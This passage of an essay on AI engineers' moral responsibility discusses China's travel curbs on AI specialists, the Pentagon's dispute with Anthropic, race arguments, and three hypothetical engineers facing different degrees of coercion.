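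The statement was valuable mainly because it let people learn about each other's views. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A long public list of dissenters can have the opposite effect to the slogans in Havel's shop windows. An engineer at Google who thought that only cranks worried about the pace of research could find her own vice-president on the list. Anonymous signatures help less, because she can't learn from them whether the person at the next desk signed.

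It also weakens the companies' best excuse. Before July, a chief executive could say he would like to slow down but had no reason to think his rivals would listen. Afterwards, he knew that senior people at nearly all of them had asked for the same thing. He could still say he needed the government's help, but he could also have contacted his rivals directly. Schulman wrote that he would like the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

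If an engineer stays because she thinks she can make things safer from inside, she would do so mostly by speaking up, so it is hard to see how she could have no duty to speak up. How much she owes depends on what she knows, how much influence she has and what she could lose by speaking up. A junior engineer on a visa might do enough by reporting a fault to the right person. A chief scientist who signs a letter to the government and then starts the next training run on schedule has done very little, because he could have asked for conditions on that run himself.

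Voice can also work for people who think they are replaceable. A company could replace one pretraining researcher within weeks, but it could not easily replace several hundred at once, along with the people who would train their successors. If the signers agreed on a few things they would not do, such as start a self-improving system that outside evaluators had not examined, none of them would have to resign alone and achieve nothing. The inmates of Bureau No. 29 could in principle have refused together too, but they would have risked their lives, while engineers at an AI company would mostly be risking their jobs.

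## What changes when a state puts pressure on AI engineers?

An engineer who resigns from an American AI company mostly risks money and a career, but a government can threaten her with much worse. In 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told selected AI specialists that they needed permission to go abroad, and the American government cut off an AI company that would not let the military use its model for everything the law allowed. Neither measure by itself forces an engineer to do particular work, so it isn't clear how much either one reduces her responsibility for the work she does.

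### From advice to permission

According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, in March 2025 the Chinese government advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it was worried about data leaks, stolen technology and American companies poaching staff. The advice was not formally binding. Some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips but did not necessarily need approval.

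A stricter measure followed in the spring of 2026, when Chinese officials reportedly barred two of the founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving the country. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The officials were investigating the sale, which they later ordered Meta to undo.

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times in May 2026, described a broader system, based on unnamed sources. Selected people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but restricting employees of private companies was unusual. Officials were choosing people by how important they seemed to the country, not just by rank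 or employer. Bloomberg did not learn how many people were on the list.

In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed permission even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list.

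Bloomberg cites no published rule that contains the approval system, and the industry ministry did not answer its questions. A separate, public regulation took effect on 15 September, after Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July. Article 4, in the translation accompanying Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

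Readers of Article 4 disagree about when it allows a ban. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that it applies only to people who have committed a violation, and that officials may not ban someone solely because of her occupation or employer. They also note that it sets no fixed length for the ban. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control organisation, thinks the article gives officials a legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule.

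Article 4's wording favours Song and Guan's reading, but that reading protects engineers only if officials follow it. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). If Song and Guan are right, Article 4 cannot authorise the system Bloomberg described, which selects people for the importance of their work, whether or not they have broken a rule.

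A proposal from October 2026 could bring many more engineers under Article 4. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the government wants to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including the source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of products above certain performance thresholds, but not technology that is already open. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review employees who plan to join a foreign competitor. An engineer who moved to a laboratory abroad would still know how her old employer trained its model.

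### What does a travel ban excuse?

An engineer who is banned from going abroad may still be able to leave a project. Kapitsa could not leave the Soviet Union, but he did get out of its bomb project. An engineer in Hangzhou who cannot fly to California might still be able to move from a surveillance system to a translation app in the same city. If she could do so without serious consequences, the ban excuses her for not emigrating but not for working on surveillance.

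It is much harder to establish whether she could. The Straits Times and Bloomberg describe controls on travel but mention nobody who changed employers, asked for different work or turned down a project. Article 4 does not regulate jobs inside China. The lack of reported cases doesn't show that refusing is safe, because anyone the authorities had punished for it would have good reason not to talk to a reporter. But a government that restricts travel does not necessarily imprison people for changing jobs. Judging these engineers fairly would require a collection of real cases of refusal, like the one Kitterman compiled for German soldiers and policemen.

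An engineer on the list can hardly defend herself by saying that anyone could do her job, because her government has decided that she is unusually important. But like Landau, she may have a stronger plea of duress.

Officials can also turn travel permission into a threat without changing any rules. Suppose an official tells an engineer that her son may take up a university place abroad as long as she stays on her current project. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. Measured against that right, the official is threatening to keep her son at home, though this could pass for an offer compared with what normally happens to such families now. The threat might excuse her for staying on a project that does little harm, but few people would think that her son's place at a foreign university excused her for helping to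 find and imprison dissidents.

An engineer may have to guess whether such a threat exists. Under Article 6 of the regulation, officials must give her written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to challenge it, unless telling her could affect national security. She may therefore not find out about the ban until she reaches the border, and even then nobody has to tell her the reason for it. So she can reasonably fear more than the authorities intend.

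When she took the job also matters. A researcher who came home from abroad in 2023 could not have known that she would later need permission to leave. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the journeys of people like her "might be one way". Somebody who accepts a post on a strategic project today knows about the risk. She does nothing wrong by accepting if the project is harmless, but if she expects it to become harmful, she should think before joining about how she will get out.

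### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, the government put pressure on a company, Anthropic. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a court petition. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special policy on permitted uses. That September it asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

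Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on an appeals court's opinion for what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The government did much more than stop buying the company's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

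Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August the court in California struck down the measures before it, calling the government's record "slim", and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law at issue in California concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the one in Washington covered "any person" who might manipulate it.

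The majority in Washington thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This law therefore gives no special protection to a refusal on grounds of conscience.

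The department can currently remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the wider ban is not in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

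### Pressing a company and pressing its staff

These measures made it expensive for Anthropic to refuse, some more legitimately than others, but none made it supply what it had refused. A customer who stops buying does not normally take away anything the seller is owed, so losing the Pentagon's business is like losing a job for declining to do it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who thinks the Californian court was wrong, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But if a maker of tank parts uses Claude to run its payroll, the government has no obvious right to stop it. The ban on unrelated business took away customers Anthropic would otherwise have kept, so by either of Nozick's baselines it was a threat to any company considering the same refusal.

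State pressure would be a rather weak excuse for a company that gave in. Anthropic refused and was still able to go public that November. A start-up that sells only to the armed forces might not survive a similar ban, and its founders would deserve some sympathy. But the risk of losing a business doesn't excuse helping a government spy on a whole population.

The company's employees had even less to fear, because none of the measures was aimed at them. An engineer whose employer accepts an "any lawful use" clause can resign the same day. Engineers could still resign if the government used a tougher law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them first, and anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. But it expressly excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution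 forbids forced labour except as a punishment for crime. Lawyers might dispute whether the Act could make a company retrain an AI model. If the government did use it for that, a chief executive might be able to cite the threat of prison as an excuse, but the engineers who did the work could not.

An engineer who stays after her company accepts such a clause no longer knows what her work will be used for. She may build a tool for summarising documents that the army later uses to sort intercepted messages. She could say that the department is now responsible for deciding how to use it. Douglas described this bargain, in which scientists give up their autonomy along with the duty to think about harm. The appeals court's reasoning suggests why some of the responsibility stays with the engineer. According to Mondaq, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military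 operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivering it. If so, the people who train a model help decide what it will and won't do, whoever the contract puts in charge.

The government's best argument is that it should decide how its military operates within the law. WFMD, an American radio station, quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying in February that the department "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's two restrictions would have barely limited what the department wanted to do. But the department did not want a supplier to have the final say over lawful operations, and this objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. An elected government has a good claim to decide what its army does, but that doesn't by itself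 give it a claim to any particular engineer's help.

### If we refuse, will they get ahead?

Governments and companies often justify work on AI by pointing to a rival state. They argue that powerful AI will bring military and economic advantages, that a hostile country is trying to get them, and that it would use them worse than ours would. An engineer who refuses, they say, weakens her own side without making the world safer. This is the lesser-evil argument again, with a foreign government in place of George's keener rival.

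The argument can be right, as it arguably was for the Soviet engineers who designed bombers in 1942. But it depends on facts that can change, and Rotblat left Los Alamos when those facts changed.

The argument that the United States must keep ahead of China also has to fit the particular work. Even if the argument is right, it is hard to see how mass surveillance of Americans would help. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because an army that waits for a human decision might lose to one that doesn't. People with long experience of national security disagree about whether Anthropic's refusal did any damage. Thayer thinks the military cannot plan properly if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former officials told the appeals court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic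 Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The main difficulty with the argument is that engineers on both sides can use it. An engineer in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou each work faster because of what the other might build. They cannot both be right that the other's government would do more harm with the technology, and each has learned much of what she believes about the other country from people who want her to keep working.

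Suppose an American team finishes a military system one month sooner, and Chinese laboratories respond by finishing theirs *r* months sooner. The American lead grows by 1 − *r* months. If *r* is 0.2, the lead grows by more than three weeks. If *r* is 1, the lead does not change, and both countries will have the system a month sooner, with a month less to make it safe.

Nobody knows what *r* is, but chip policy offers a hint that it may not be small. American export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI down, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that they are doing so in the short term. But experts cited in the article also say the controls give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster. A ban on selling chips differs from an engineer's work, though, and China might have developed the chips anyway.

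One side may speed up when the other does but not slow down when the other does. A country that is behind wants to catch up whatever the leader does, so if the American team stopped for a month, the Chinese laboratories might not slow down. The Americans would then gain nothing by working harder but lose a month by stopping. The same could be true for the Chinese. Engineers in both countries could then be right that refusing alone would weaken their side, and by acting on that belief they would keep the race going.

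That is a good reason for each of them to want an agreement that binds both governments and that each government can verify. An engineer who would oppose even such an agreement is like a company that would rather win than pause together with its competitors. She does the work because she wants her country to win, not because of the rival.

### Three engineers

Suppose three engineers in different countries do identical work. Each is improving a model that reads private messages and picks out people likely to join a protest. All three know what the model is for and dislike it. A year of each engineer's improvements will lead the police to imprison ten more innocent people for a year each. Ellen can resign whenever she likes. Mei can change jobs, as far as she knows, but she can't leave the country without permission. The police have told Tomas that they will prosecute him if he stops, and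 he thinks he would have a 50% chance of going to prison for four years.

| Engineer | What refusing would cost | What the pressure excuses | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | Her salary, until she finds another job | Almost nothing | Resign, object publicly, or organise a joint refusal |
| Mei | Her salary, and perhaps official suspicion | Not emigrating, and keeping her objections quiet | Look for harmless work at home |
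| Tomas | Two expected years in prison | The work he has to do to avoid prison | Do no more than that, and watch for a safe way out |

The three contribute equally to the same kind of wrong, so the people in the cells have equal reason to be angry with each of them. But the rest of us should blame some of them more than others.

Ellen cannot plead duress. If her savings are small, we might excuse her for staying the few weeks it takes to find other work, but not for staying a second year. Her visa or shares could make leaving harder without changing this judgment much.

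Mei is the hardest to judge because her responsibility depends largely on what would happen if she asked to move. She is to blame if she never tries to find out. She could do so without mentioning civil liberties, by applying for a vacancy on another team, saying that she is tired of the subject, or turning down a promotion that would make her more valuable to the project. If colleagues have done these things and come to no harm, her position is close to Ellen's. If one of them lost his job and then found that his wife could not renew her passport, Mei has a real excuse, although a weaker one than Tomas's. In either case, the travel ban does not explain why she is still on the project, because it only keeps her in the country.

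Tomas's work adds ten years of imprisonment for other people and spares him an even chance of four years in prison, or two years on average, so he cannot justify it by comparing harms. But he probably has an excuse, since many reasonably brave people would give in to that threat. As with Nadia, the excuse would weaken if his work did far more harm.

The threat also excuses only what it forces him to do. If he suggests that the model could find journalists' sources too, he is responsible for that suggestion. If he notices that the model is picking out people who merely share a surname with a protester, he should point this out if he safely can. He may well be able to, because his superiors have their own reasons for wanting fewer mistakes. He could keep quiet about a flaw that makes the model miss real protesters if nobody would suspect that he had noticed it, but we can't demand that he risk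 being suspected.

Ellen may also be able to help Mei and Tomas. Officials in their countries can defend their systems by pointing out that free countries build them too, and can tell their engineers that nobody refuses this kind of work. If Ellen resigns and says why, both claims become a little harder to believe. She would risk only her job, but Mei and Tomas could not safely make the same statement.
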